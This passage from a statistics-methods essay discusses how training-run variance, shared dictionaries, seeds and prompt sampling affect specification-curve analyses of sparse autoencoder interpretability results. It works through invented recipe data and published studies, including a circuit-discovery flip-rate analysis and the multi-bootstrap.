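The analyst can't be sure that the recipes differ in their variability. The variance of C is nine times that of A, but with five runs each, two recipes with equal variances would produce a ratio this extreme slightly more than 5% of the time. She also chose the most extreme pair, which makes a large ratio more likely. Pooling the variances gives her 16 degrees of freedom and a narrower interval, from 0.75 to 1.52 times the estimate, but it assumes equal variances. Separate estimates avoid that assumption but are very imprecise. The measured differences in stability between SAE types are a good reason to show the separate estimates, perhaps with the pooled one for comparison.

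The 62% is also uncertain. If all four recipes had the same mean, run variation would account for 100% of the spread in a one-run curve. An F-test of equal means gives F = 4.06 with 3 and 16 degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.025), which is evidence against that possibility, though not overwhelming.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) decomposed variance in a similar way using real SAEs. He trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, a design that nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, on Gemma 2 2B. The variants differed only in the number of nested levels, and he trained each with three seeds. He evaluated ten snapshots from each run and divided the variance of every score into parts for the variant, the seed and the snapshot. Of 34 metrics, only seven had a share of variance between variants that was clearly larger than chance would produce, and four of those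 were basic measures of reconstruction.

For several other metrics, a different variant won on each of the three seeds. This would happen 37.5% of the time if the variants were equally good, so these metrics gave little evidence that any variant was better, although a researcher with one seed would still have found a winner. Chanin calls three seeds the minimum for such a decomposition and warns that the individual shares are imprecise, as we would also expect from the table above.

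His design includes two kinds of repetition that can't replace training runs. The ten snapshots come from the same run and share its starting weights. Separately, he repeated each evaluation five times with different seeds on a single Gemma Scope SAE. This isolates the randomness of the evaluation, which would be an extra term in the model above, but doesn't measure how much the score would change with a new dictionary. The standard deviation across repeats was 0.2% of the mean for some metrics but reached 23% for one score that measures how selectively ablation affects a concept. On that score, two SAEs evaluated once each would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable, and the average score was only 0.094.

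### Shared dictionaries and matching seed numbers

An analyst rarely trains a new dictionary for every specification. Three dictionary sizes and four types of ablation give twelve specifications, so five runs of each would require 60 dictionaries if every run used a new one. She could instead train five dictionaries of each size, 15 in total, and apply all four ablations to each.

The second design needs a quarter as much training and compares the ablations more precisely, because each dictionary's peculiarities partly cancel. But the four specifications that use the same dictionary also share the random variation from training it. If she trains only one dictionary of each size, the twelve points on her curve come from only three independent training runs. Four points may lie together at the bottom because one dictionary happened to turn out badly, and the rows under the curve would make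 this look like an effect of dictionary size.

Averaging doesn't remove luck that the results share. If k results each have variance V and an average correlation of ρ, their mean has variance

V/k + ((k − 1)/k)ρV.

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) uses this formula to explain why repeated tests of a machine learning method help less than researchers expect if some random choice stays fixed throughout. As k grows, the first term approaches zero and the second approaches ρV. With V = 0.0359 and four ablations, the variance of the mean is 0.0090 if the results are independent. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 0.0359, so the extra ablations do not make the average more precise.

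Seed numbers can create the opposite problem by making unrelated runs look matched. Suppose the analyst uses seeds 1 to 5 for a TopK SAE with 16,384 features and again for a ReLU SAE with 32,768. The generator produces the same sequence of numbers both times, but the code puts them into matrices of different shapes, so the two SAEs with seed 3 start from different weights and are not a matched pair.

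Treating unrelated runs as pairs can distort the standard error. In the worked example, the difference between A and B is 0.20, and its standard error is 0.079 if the analyst correctly treats the runs as unrelated. Pairing the runs in the order listed gives 0.096 instead. Renumbering the same runs before pairing them could give anything from 0.035 to 0.106.

If two specifications use SAEs of the same size with the same starting weights and differ only in the amount of training data, the seed is crossed with the amount of data, and the analyst should compare runs with the same seed in pairs. The same applies if the seed also fixes the order of the training text, which even SAEs of different sizes can share. Pairing may cancel some of the variation due to the seed, though the two SAEs can still diverge during training. If the analyst doesn't plan to pair runs, using different seed numbers for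 every specification prevents confusion.

### Comparing choices with sampling in personality research

Psychologists and epidemiologists have used much larger datasets to compare the effects of chance and analytic choices. Klau, Schönbrodt and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the vibration of effects due to model, data pre-processing, and sampling*, used an online personality survey with 84,045 complete responses to study, among other things, whether neuroticism is related to being in a relationship and whether extraversion is related to physical activity.

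They varied one source at a time and kept the others at a "favorite" setting:

- For the choice of model, they included or left out ten control variables in every combination, which gave 1,024 models.
- For pre-processing, they combined different rules for outliers, eligibility and the definition of variables, which gave 384 versions of the data.
- For sampling, they drew 1,000 random subsets, each with half of the participants.

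Half-size subsets of the participants vary around the full result about as much as fresh full-size samples would vary around the truth. Halving the sample size doubles the variance of an average, but drawing without replacement from the same participants halves it again. An analyst can use half of her prompts in the same way, as long as her result behaves roughly like an average over prompts.

Klau and colleagues expressed each association as an odds ratio and divided the 99th percentile of the results by the 1st. A value of 1 means no variation. The table shows the values for representative datasets of three sizes:

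| Association | Participants | Sampling | Model | Pre-processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism and relationship status | 5,000 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| | 15,000 | 1.09 | 1.14 | 1.05 |
| | 50,000 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.04 |
| Extraversion and physical activity | 5,000 | 1.17 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| | 15,000 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| | 50,000 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.09 |

With 500 participants, the value for sampling was about 1.8. It fell towards 1 as the sample grew, while the values for models and pre-processing levelled off above 1. Whether chance or analytic choices matter more therefore depends on the sample size. An SAE study has two sample sizes, the number of prompts and the number of runs.

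Klau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the robustness of observational associations to model, measurement and sampling uncertainty*, simulated health data for up to 200,000 people. As the sample grew, sampling variation almost disappeared, but variation from measurement error and model choice remained. Using a single dictionary similarly introduces measurement error.

Varying one source at a time takes fewer runs, but the estimate depends on the settings at which the other sources are fixed. In the worked example, five training runs give a standard deviation of 0.08 with recipe A and 0.24 with recipe D. An analyst who trained only her favorite recipe might apply the wrong figure to the whole curve.

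Klau and colleagues also varied models and pre-processing together, which gave 294,912 feasible analyses, and split the variance between the two. With 50,000 participants, the choice of model explained 89.5% of the variance for neuroticism and 61.7% for extraversion. For the association between conscientiousness and education, pre-processing explained 97.8% in the full sample, nearly all of it from how they defined education. Klau and colleagues acknowledge that these percentages depend on the question and on which options the researchers listed. The 62% in the worked example would likewise be lower if the analyst had included a fifth recipe with a very different mean.

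### Decomposing variance with specr

Analysts can use the R package specr to split the variance of a specification curve. Its guide to variance decomposition describes a multilevel model that treats each analytic choice as a random factor and estimates each choice's share of the variance. In the guide's example, with 192 specifications, the choice of outcome variable accounts for 89.8% of the variance, three other choices together account for 5.6%, and 4.6% is residual. Allowing for interactions between choices reduces the residual to 2.9%.

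Treating the analytic choices as random is only a convenience. In the example, the two options for the outcome variable were not sampled from a population of outcomes, so the share of variation attributed to that choice applies only to those two options.

The example uses ordinary regressions, which have no run variation. For SAEs, the same analysis with one run per specification would have no term for runs. If the analyst trained a separate dictionary for each specification, run variation goes into the residual, together with any interactions she left out. The package's manual, *Conducting and Visualizing Specification Curve Analyses* (Masur and Scharkow, 2023), likewise explains that choices missing from the formula become part of the residual. In that case, a small residual is reassuring, because run variation can't be much larger than the residual that contains it.

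However, a small residual provides no reassurance if several specifications share one dictionary. With one dictionary of each size and four ablations, all the results for a given size contain the same run effect. The software can't separate this run effect from the effect of dictionary size, so it includes the run effect in its estimate of the size effect.

The remedy is to train several runs and keep one row of data for every combination of recipe, run and prompt. In the notation that specr uses, the formula for the model in this section is

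`effect ~ 1 + (1|recipe) + (1|recipe:run) + (1|prompt) + (1|recipe:prompt)`

The term `recipe:run` specifies that runs are nested in recipes. If the analyst writes `(1|run)` instead and numbers the runs 1 to 5 under every recipe, the model will fit a shared effect for all runs with the same number, which is another form of the false match between seeds. If several ablations use the same dictionary, she should add a term for the ablation and give each dictionary its own label, so that the four results from one dictionary are grouped together.

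For results already averaged over prompts, like those in the worked example, the model `effect ~ 1 + (1|recipe)` is enough. In that example, the estimated recipe variance is 0.0220, and the residual variance, which is now the run variance, is 0.0359. The standard model assumes the residual variance is the same for every recipe, so the analyst still has to check each recipe separately.

### Dividing the budget

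Bouthillier and colleagues measured sources of variation in ordinary machine learning benchmarks. On five tasks, including image classification and the prediction of protein binding, they varied one source of randomness at a time and reran training 200 times with the others fixed. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the data. The separate variances didn't add up to the total, because the sources interact.

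These results are about the accuracy of trained classifiers, so an analyst can't use them to predict whether seeds or prompts will matter more for her dictionaries. The findings on budgets apply more generally. The ideal procedure, which repeats the whole process 100 times, including the search for good settings, took 1,070 hours. Searching once and then randomizing everything else took 21 hours and was nearly as precise for some tasks. Randomizing only the starting weights was much less useful, since even in the best case 100 such runs were only about as precise as two repetitions of the whole process.

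Bouthillier and colleagues recommend randomizing as many sources of variation as possible. This is good advice for estimating an average, but an analyst who changes the starting weights, data order and prompts together can't tell which of them caused the variation. To separate variation between runs from variation between prompts, she can randomize the weights and data order together in every run, since both belong to the run, and test all the runs on the same prompts.

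How many prompts she needs depends on what they cost. If training one dictionary costs as much as testing c prompts, and she mainly wants to compare specifications, the most efficient number of prompts is roughly

n = √(c × σ²(remainder)/σ²(run)).

This formula ignores the interaction. With c = 10,000 and the standard deviations from the earlier example (0.3 for the remainder and 0.2 for runs), it gives 150 prompts. Beyond that, money is better spent on another run. But testing 1,000 prompts instead of 150 would raise the cost of each run by only about 8%, and it would also reduce the interaction and the uncertainty about the curve's height. So it is better to use too many prompts than too few, provided that enough money remains for a second or third run.

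Choosing how many recipes to include and how many runs to give each is harder, because recipes are not a sample that she can enlarge to gain precision. The list should contain the recipes she considers defensible. If she can train 20 dictionaries and has 20 recipes, training each once would teach her nothing about run variation. Ten recipes with two runs each give ten degrees of freedom for a pooled estimate of that variation, and four recipes with five runs each give 16. Two runs per recipe are a sensible minimum for a pooled estimate, but she would learn almost nothing about how much any single recipe varies. If she can't train that many dictionaries, she can shorten the list on substantive grounds, or train most recipes once and a few very different ones several times. With the second option, she has to assume that the other recipes vary to a similar extent.

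Giving every recipe the same number of runs is simpler than giving more to the recipes that vary most, and nearly as good. In the worked example, the best division of 20 runs would be roughly two for A, four for B and seven each for C and D. Compared with five runs each, this would lower the average variance of the four means by about 11%, from 0.0072 to 0.0064, but she would have to know the standard deviations in advance. Extra runs are most valuable when a particular conclusion depends on them, such as whether the effect under D is positive. She should decide on the number of extra runs beforehand, because stopping as soon as the average looks right is another form of selective reporting.

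Choices that need no new training, such as the type of ablation, hardly affect this budget, so she can apply every option to every dictionary.

### When only one public dictionary exists

Large dictionaries take a lot of compute to train, so an analyst may have only one for the model she studies. All her specifications then share the same run effect. Even if the curve is narrow and clearly above zero, another run of the same recipe might have put the whole curve below zero.

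The researcher should train a few more SAEs with the published recipe if she can. If the full recipe is too expensive, she could train several SAEs with smaller dictionaries, but the variation between those runs may be quite different from that of the full-size SAE, because dictionary size doesn't affect stability consistently. Other SAEs from the same release can't replace these extra runs, because they differ in size or layer and may have related starting weights.

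Without new runs, the analyst can restrict her claim to the dictionary she has, or calculate how much variation between runs it would take to change her conclusion about the recipe. Suppose the average effect in the public dictionary is 0.30 and she has enough prompts to ignore prompt variation. With one run, the 95% confidence interval for the recipe's average excludes zero only if the standard deviation between runs is less than 0.30/1.96, or about 0.15. In the worked example, recipe A is well within this limit, B is just over it, and C and D are far beyond it. She can report the limit so that readers can compare it with measurements from similar recipes. This is less convincing than a second training run, but it makes the assumption behind the broader claim explicit.

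## Drawing the curve and reading it

The invented table has four recipes, A to D, with five training runs each. An analyst could draw at least three curves from these twenty results, depending on what each point represents. Readers who saw different curves could disagree about whether the effect is reliably positive.

### One table and three curves

The first option is to plot one run per recipe, which is all she would have if she had trained each recipe once. The first, third and fourth runs each give one negative result in four, from recipe D in the first and fourth runs and from recipe C in the third. The second and fifth runs give none.

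Runs with the same number in different recipes have no connection, so the analyst could just as easily have drawn the first run of A, the fourth of B, and so on. Of the 5⁴ = 625 possible combinations, 300 contain no negative result, 275 contain one and 50 contain two. Only 120 (19%) rank the recipes in the same order as their five-run averages. A one-run curve shows what an analyst might find after training each recipe once, but it is poor evidence about which recipe gives the largest effect.

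The second option is to plot every run as a specification. The curve then has twenty points between −0.20 and 0.60, and 17 of them are positive. This share estimates the chance of a positive result for someone who picks one of the four recipes at random and trains it once, which few people would want to do. The ends of the curve also depend on how many dictionaries she trains. If D's runs follow a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation in the table, the lowest of five runs will be about −0.18 on average, and the lowest of fifty about −0.43. Training more dictionaries could therefore make the effect look more fragile, even though she would know more about the recipe.

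The third option is to plot the average of each recipe's runs. All four averages are positive, from 0.10 to 0.50, but 95% intervals calculated from each recipe's own runs exclude zero only for A and B. The interval for D is −0.19 to 0.39. With the pooled run variance, the interval for C would also exclude zero (0.02 to 0.38), so she should state which variance she used. This is the curve to use for comparing recipes, because each point is a recipe and each interval shows the uncertainty in that recipe's average.

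### The recipe's average and the next run

An interval for a recipe's average doesn't tell a colleague what to expect from her own dictionary. With R runs that have mean m and standard deviation s, the interval for the average is

m ± t × s/√R,

while the range that should contain the next run is

m ± t × s√(1 + 1/R).

For five runs and 95% coverage, t is 2.78. The second range is wider because the next run varies around the recipe's average, which is itself uncertain. If the runs follow a normal distribution, the four recipes give:

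| Recipe | 95% interval for the average | 95% range for the next run | Chance that the next run is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.26 to 0.74 | under 1% |
| B | 0.10 to 0.50 | −0.18 to 0.78 | 8% |
| C | −0.09 to 0.49 | −0.52 to 0.92 | 24% |
| D | −0.19 to 0.39 | −0.62 to 0.82 | 36% |

The next run of D has about a one in three chance of being negative, even though D's average is positive. The two ranges also support different conclusions about B. Its average is clearly above zero, but someone who trains one dictionary with this recipe still has roughly a one in twelve chance of finding a negative effect.

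As the analyst trains more runs, the interval for the average shrinks towards a single value, but the range for the next run stops shrinking once she knows the recipe's mean and standard deviation well. If the true standard deviation of D is 0.24, about 95% of its runs will fall within 0.46 of its average, however many she trains.

She should use the interval for the average if her claim is about what the recipe tends to produce, and the range for the next run if she claims that others will find the effect in their own dictionaries. Many readers will assume that any error bar shows the interval for the average unless the caption identifies it as the range for the next run.

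### What to put on the curve

In *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, a blog post introducing the paper by Rohrer and her co-authors, Hullman (2026) asks how multiverses can be useful to readers who may already struggle with the uncertainty in a single analysis. A curve that combines choices, runs and prompts is even harder to read, so it helps to show each source of variation in its own part of the plot.

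For a claim about recipes or about the model, the analyst can draw each specification as a point at the average of its runs, with an inner bar for run variation. With only five runs per specification, she can also add a small dot for each run, to show that two of D's five runs were negative. She should mark specifications that share dictionaries, for example by giving their points the same symbol.

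Prompt uncertainty needs a separate bar when all the specifications use the same prompts, because it mostly moves the curve as a whole. If the analyst added this shared uncertainty to every inner bar, the bars would overlap more, and readers might doubt differences between specifications that the prompts could not have caused. To estimate the shared uncertainty, the analyst can repeatedly resample the prompts, apply each resample to every specification, and record the curve's average height. In the earlier example with 100 prompts, the shared error had a standard deviation of 0.05, so a single bar in the margin would extend about 0.10 in each direction. Resampling also shows how much the gaps between specifications vary with the prompts, and the analyst can include that variation in the inner bars.

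A curve sorted by size rises even if none of the choices matters. If the four recipes were identical, with the pooled standard deviation of 0.19 between runs, the highest and lowest of four single runs would still differ by about 0.39 on average. For averages of five runs, the expected gap would be about 0.17. The bars help readers judge how much of the slope could come from sorting noisy results.

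Some published curves already have intervals. In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a study of whether news outlets cover China more when their country trades more with it. They ran 144 combinations of decisions, such as which keywords count as a mention of China, and plotted each estimate with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, according to the model). Every estimate was positive, so the results would have looked unanimous without the intervals, some of which included zero (shown in another colour).

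An analyst who copies this design has to check which sources of variation her intervals cover. The standard error that software reports for an ablation effect usually describes variation between prompts within one dictionary, so a plot can show intervals and still leave out variation between runs entirely.

Linde and colleagues also recommend showing which combinations of decisions fail to produce a result, since researchers often leave them out. For dictionaries, the equivalent is a run without the feature under study. If three of five runs have the feature, the analyst can print "3 of 5" below the point so that readers can tell an average over three runs from an average over five.

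A p-box is another plot that keeps chance and choice apart, but it doesn't draw a point for each specification. Rohrer and colleagues describe Milliways, a visualisation tool that uses p-boxes for this purpose. Each specification has its own probability distribution, which gives the chance of a result below any chosen value. A p-box shows the lowest and highest of these chances across specifications. For the invented recipes, the chance that the next run falls below zero ranges from under 1% for A to 36% for D. The plot doesn't average these chances, because that would require a probability that each recipe is the right one.

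### A distribution for each specification

*Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* proposes replacing each specification's point with a probability distribution for the quantity of interest. The distribution can come from an estimate and its standard error, from bootstrap resampling, or from a Bayesian analysis. Researchers can then measure how far apart two specifications are in both their estimates and their uncertainty. If both distributions are normal, with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, one common measure, the Wasserstein distance, is

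√((m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²).

In a simulated example with eight specifications, the largest difference between two estimates was 0.187, while the largest distance between two distributions was 0.195. Most of the distance came from the difference in estimates. But some specifications had the same estimate and different standard errors, and their points would have been at the same height on an ordinary curve.

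The proposal suits dictionaries well, because recipes can differ in stability as well as in average effect. For A and D, the averages differ by 0.40 and the standard deviations by 0.16, so the distance between their run distributions is 0.43. C and D have the same standard deviation, so their distance of 0.10 equals the difference between their averages.

The framework also summarises the multiverse with a barycentre, the distribution with the smallest average squared distance to those in the multiverse. For normal distributions, its mean is the average of their means and its standard deviation is the average of their standard deviations. The barycentre of the four recipes has a mean of 0.275 and a standard deviation of 0.18. The recipes' average squared distance from it is 0.026. About 84% of this comes from differences between their means and 16% from differences in how much their runs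 vary.

These percentages depend on which distribution the analyst assigns to a recipe. The figures above use the distribution of individual runs. If she used the uncertainty of each recipe's average instead, all the standard deviations would shrink by a factor of √5, and the second share would fall from 16% to about 4%. This is the same choice as between an interval for the average and a range for the next run.

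The summaries are descriptive, so a large distance between two recipes might reflect a real difference or an unlucky set of runs, and the standard deviation of the barycentre isn't a standard error for the average effect. Anything missing from the data will also be missing from the distributions. For example, if the analyst trains one dictionary per recipe and bootstraps only the prompts, each distribution will be too narrow for a claim about the recipe.

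### Reading the estimates or finding the choices that matter

Researchers disagree about what a reader should take from a multiverse. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, distinguish two positions. On the estimate-centred position, the collection of results is meaningful in itself, so it makes sense to report its range or the share of significant results. On the specification-centred position, readers should always interpret a result together with the choices that produced it, and the purpose of a multiverse is to find which choices change the conclusion. They cite a review by Modrák, who found that about a quarter of published multiverse analyses are estimate-centred.

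Ganslmeier and Vlandas took both positions in their dispute with Auspurg. They first counted the significant results among 3.6 billion specifications to argue that findings in political science are not robust. In their reply to Auspurg, they described their method as a way to identify the decisions that matter most. Linde and colleagues consider this description much closer to the specification-centred position, but acknowledge that the original study already included a supplementary analysis of where the variation came from.

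The estimate-centred position is useful to someone who needs to know whether any defensible analysis gives a harmful result, because they care about the lowest estimate, whichever choices produced it. Leamer's extreme bounds analysis, an older method from economics, finds the smallest and largest estimates. But extra seeds distort this reading more easily than any other, because the lowest estimate keeps falling as the analyst trains more runs.

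Seeds can also make a misleading plot more convincing. A density plot shows the results as a smooth hump without showing the choices behind them. Linde and colleagues warn that this makes it especially easy to mistake the results for a probability distribution. If an analyst adds fifty seeds per specification, part of the spread will come from random variation, and readers will find it even harder to remember that the rest reflects the options she happened to list.

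Splitting the specifications by their assumptions can change how a reader should interpret the estimates. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) did this for three well-known multiverses, keeping only specifications that fitted an explicit set of causal assumptions. One finding remained fragile. The instability of another came from specifications that none of the assumptions justified, and for the third, the restriction reversed the verdict of fragility. An analyst with results for both a released dictionary and its recipe has a similar reason to draw two curves, because the two claims have different estimands.

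The specification-centred position needs a way to measure how much each choice matters. Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, propose two measures. Let y(c, b) be the result when the decision of interest has option c and all the other decisions have the combination b. If we measure spread by the variance, the two are:

- Main effect: Var over c of [average over b of y(c, b)]. Average over everything else first, then see how much the options differ.
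- Total effect: average over b of [Var over c of y(c, b)]. Hold everything else fixed, see how much the options differ, then average.

A decision can have a large total effect and no main effect. Rewolinski and colleagues construct an example with three decisions, each with two options. Switching the first or second decision always changes a model's accuracy by 5 percentage points, but the direction depends on which option the other takes. Switching the third always changes accuracy by 4 points in the same direction. The first two have larger total effects (0.000625, compared with 0.0004), but their main effects are zero because the increases and decreases cancel. A linear regression of the results on the three decisions, without interactions, also gives the first two no importance.

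This kind of cancellation may be common. Rewolinski and colleagues cite an analysis of many research teams' results on the same question, which found that most of the variation came from interactions between decisions.

Total effects are sensitive to run variation. Rewolinski and colleagues calculate importance directly from the results, without fitting a model, because a multiverse already contains every analysis of interest. Linde and colleagues make a related argument for their plot, a decision tree that splits the specifications by the most influential choices. They see no problem with a tree that fits the results perfectly, because the tree isn't meant to generalise to other multiverses.

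Both arguments work when rerunning a specification gives the same number. With dictionaries, each result depends on a training run drawn from an unlimited number of possible runs. Suppose a decision has two options that make no difference, and the analyst trains one new dictionary per specification. The decision's expected total effect is then half the pooled run variance of 0.036, or 0.018, which is close to the 0.022 she estimated for the real differences between recipes. Adding more decisions to the grid doesn't lower this expected effect. A perfectly fitting tree has the same weakness, because some of its splits will separate runs that differ only by chance.

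Averaging over five runs reduces the spurious effect to about 0.004, and she can subtract the rest using her estimate of the run variance. Run variance distorts the main effect much less, because the main effect averages over all the other decisions before comparing the options. That makes it a safer way to find recipe choices with a consistent effect, but it can be badly misleading as a measure of how much the seed matters.

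### The flip rate in Mahale's grid

Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity*, a single-author preprint from August 2026, includes the seed among its analytic choices and measures how much each choice contributes to disagreement. The study tests circuit discovery on one model, GPT-2 small, and one task, the name task (IOI). Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts using the same tool would file the same statement in the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

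He pre-registered a grid of seven axes, with every option taken from a published implementation. A fixed program turned each circuit into a standard claim. The results cover 15,840 specifications, one seventh fewer than the 18,480 he planned. One of the seven documented discovery objectives turned out not to run on this task, which would account for the difference.

Only 7,561 of the 15,840 specifications produced a claim. The other 52% failed a threshold that Mahale had fixed in advance. Specifications failed more often under some evaluation metrics than others, so the metrics don't have equal weight in the results. Reporting how many specifications each option lost, as he recommends, would let readers tell a rare option from one that usually failed, which they can't do from the surviving results alone.

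His main measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs of specifications that give different claims. If N specifications produce a claim and n(c) of them give claim c, it can be written as

F = 1 − Σ n(c)(n(c) − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

The flip rate is 0 if all specifications agree and approaches 1 if nearly every pair disagrees. Mahale found a rate of 73.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 72.5% to 73.8%. The most common claim accounted for 41.1% of the specifications.

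Much of this disagreement is about the size of the circuit, which is part of the claim. Of the 7,561 circuits, 2,492 have 10 connections and 2,067 have 10,000, so about 18% of all pairs combine one circuit of each of these sizes. Among pairs of circuits of the same size, the flip rate falls to 27%. Size influenced the flip rate more than any of the seven axes did, though it wasn't an axis itself because it results from other choices. Specifications with 5,000 or 10,000 connections all agreed with others of their size, while 45% of pairs with 10 connections disagreed.

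The circuits themselves differ, as well as the wording of the claims. The median overlap between two circuits was 4% (by Jaccard index). Two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of examples, barely more than expected by chance from their accuracies. These circuits are therefore less interchangeable than those Bayat Makou and colleagues found for their copying task. Whether the figures hold for other models is unknown. Mahale has pre-registered a smaller grid on Pythia 160M but hadn't run it when he published.

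He also calculated how much the flip rate would fall if everyone used the same option on one axis. Standardising the evaluation metric lowers it the most, by 0.1377, to 59.4%. Standardising the seed lowers it by only 0.0009. A reader could easily conclude that the choice of seed hardly matters and that a single seed is enough.

### Why 0.0009 does not show that seeds are harmless

That conclusion doesn't follow. The argument below relies only on Mahale's published figures and the definition of the flip rate, though it is not one of his results.

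Standardising the seed means comparing only pairs of specifications that share one. Suppose each seed has the same number of specifications, and let p(c, k) be the share of specifications under seed k that give claim c. With thousands of specifications, the reduction in the flip rate is almost exactly

F − F(same seed) = Σ over c of [Var over k of p(c, k)].

The right-hand side depends only on the share of each claim under each seed, so it is zero whenever these shares are the same across seeds, even if every specification changes its claim from one seed to the next. Suppose a new seed moves a hundred specifications from claim X to claim Y and a hundred others from Y to X. Two hundred analysts would have to change their conclusions, but the shares would stay the same and the reduction would be zero.

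Fixing the seed therefore removes only a shift common to the specifications as a whole, which is the flip-rate version of a main effect. If there were only two claims, a reduction of 0.0009 would mean that each claim's share varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. The small reduction means that no sample of prompts pushed the results as a whole strongly towards one claim. It also means that analysts would hardly agree any more than before if they all adopted the same seed, which answers Mahale's question.

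The pooled flip rate also gives almost no weight to the comparisons that would reveal an effect of the seed on a single specification. With five seeds, each specification has at most four partners that differ from it only in the seed, out of 7,560 partners in total. Even if all four always produced a different claim, they would contribute only about 0.0005 to the flip rate of 0.7316.

The same thing happens in the invented table. If the analyst plotted all twenty runs as specifications and gave each run number a row below the curve, the marks in these rows would look fairly evenly spread, which usually suggests that a choice has little influence. The average effect is 0.26 for run 1, 0.30 for runs 2, 3 and 5, and 0.21 for run 4. The main effect of the run number is only 2% of the total variance, but its total effect, with the recipe held fixed, is 57%.

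The right check is to compare seeds while holding every other axis fixed. For each combination of the other six axes, the analyst calculates the share of seed pairs that give different claims, then averages these shares over the combinations. In the invented table, with the sign of the effect as the claim, 25% of pairs that differ only in seed disagree. Among all pairs of the twenty results, 27% disagree, so holding the other axes fixed barely reduces disagreement.

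This check could show that the seed changes the claim for almost no specifications or for most of them, and the 0.0009 is not enough to tell which. Circuits from different bootstrap samples of prompts differ considerably, which is a reason to expect more than a negligible effect, but a circuit can change without changing the claim that Mahale's program derives from it.

Discards complicate the check. If a combination produces a claim under only three of the five seeds, it contributes three pairs instead of ten, and the analyst can't say what the other two seeds would have shown. She should also report how often a combination produces a claim under some seeds but not others. A specification that passes the threshold with one sample of prompts and fails with another is unstable, even if it produces the same claim every time it passes.

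Bootstrapping a confidence interval for this share by drawing individual specifications with replacement makes the flip rates too low, because some pairs contain the same specification twice and can never count as a flip. On average, this happens in a fifth of pairs from a group of five and half of pairs from a group of two. Mahale had this problem with a family of statistics for groups of two to five specifications, the group size this check produces, and reported those statistics without usable intervals. One solution is to resample whole combinations of the other axes and keep each combination's seeds together, which leaves the pairs within each group intact. But the interval could still be too narrow, because combinations that differ in only one choice may give similar results.

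Mahale's seeds select prompts, so an analyst can't use the check to decide how many dictionaries to train, even if it gives a low figure. That decision requires the same comparison between training runs, with the recipe and the prompts held fixed.

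## Testing a claim across the whole curve

After drawing the curve, an analyst may want to know whether results like these could have arisen by chance if there were no effect. Simonsohn and colleagues designed the joint test, the last step of their method, to answer this. The test cannot rely on a simple formula because specifications that analyse the same data tend to be right or wrong together.

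### The joint test

For the hurricane study, the test works as follows:

1. Choose a number that summarises the curve. One option is the number of statistically significant results, which was 37 out of 1,728.
2. Make a dataset with no effect. Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the storms, which removes any link between names and deaths but leaves the rest of the data unchanged.
3. Run all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data and calculate the same summary.
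4. Repeat this many times and compare. Of 500 shuffled datasets, 425 gave at least 37 significant results, so p = 0.85 and the real curve is unremarkable.

The other summaries in the original version were the median effect and the share of results with the same sign. The 2020 version keeps the median and the share of significant results, and adds a combined Z, which pools the evidence from all K specifications. Each p-value becomes a z-score, and

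Z = Σ zₖ/√K.

The test of signs shows that agreement between specifications can be misleading. Simonsohn and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which fictitious job applicants with distinctively Black names received fewer calls from employers. All 90 specifications agreed on the direction of the effect. If the specifications were independent, they would almost never all agree by chance, but the p-value was 0.125. Since the test counts ties as half, all 90 must have agreed in about a quarter of the shuffled datasets. The number of significant results, 85 of 90, was stronger evidence (p < 0.002).

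Shuffling suits experiments, where any applicant could have received any name. For other data, the method uses a bootstrap, which specr's *Inference with specification curve analysis* describes in detail. For each specification, the software replaces y with y − bx, where b is the estimated effect of x on y, so that the estimate becomes exactly zero. It then draws rows of the data with replacement and refits every specification on the same rows, which preserves the dependence between specifications. In an example with 24 specifications, 95% of the combined Z values under the null lay between −7.57 and 6.86, compared with −1.96 and 1.96 if the specifications were independent. An analyst who looked up Z in an ordinary table would therefore find a significant effect in more than half of such null curves, although none exists.

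The comparison can also correct for faulty standard errors. Simonsohn and colleagues simulated five specifications that used an unsuitable regression model, and each gave a false positive more than 40% of the time. The joint test's false positive rate was at or just above the intended 5%, because the null datasets contained the same fault as the real one. The joint test also had more power than the individual specifications, especially when it used the combined Z.

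In each of these tests, the data change from one replicate to the next, but the list of specifications stays fixed. The original method therefore already treats sampling and analytic choices differently.

### Resampling runs and prompts together

A joint test corrects only for variation that its replicates contain, so resampling only prompts leaves out variation between runs. The standard deviations given earlier were 0.1 between runs and 0.5 between prompts. If the recipe has no effect on average, a test that resamples only prompts gives a false positive 38% of the time with one run and 100 prompts. With one run and 10,000 prompts, the rate rises to 92%.

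Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) developed the multi-bootstrap for this problem in *The MultiBERTs*. They trained the language model BERT 25 times with different starting weights and data orders. Each bootstrap replicate draws 25 models with replacement and, separately, a new set of test examples, then averages the performance of the drawn models on those examples.

Sellam and colleagues compared two ways to reduce gender bias using text with swapped pronouns: training each existing model a little longer on this text, or training new models on it from scratch. Training from scratch appeared to lower the bias score further, from 0.256 to 0.192. To test this difference, they resampled the 60 occupations in the test rather than its 720 sentences, because sentences about the same occupation are not independent. Resampling only the models gave p = 0.005, resampling only the occupations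 gave p = 0.053, and resampling both gave p = 0.132. A researcher who ignored the sampling of test items would have reported an improvement that the full analysis doesn't support.

Prompts that share a template need the same treatment. For a specification curve, the analyst saves the result for every specification, run and prompt, and repeats these steps, say, 10,000 times:

1. Draw templates with replacement, as many as she has, and keep all the prompts of each drawn template.
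2. Within each recipe, draw runs with replacement, as many as the recipe has.
3. Recalculate every specification's average from the drawn runs and prompts. All specifications use the same prompts, and those that share dictionaries also use the same runs.
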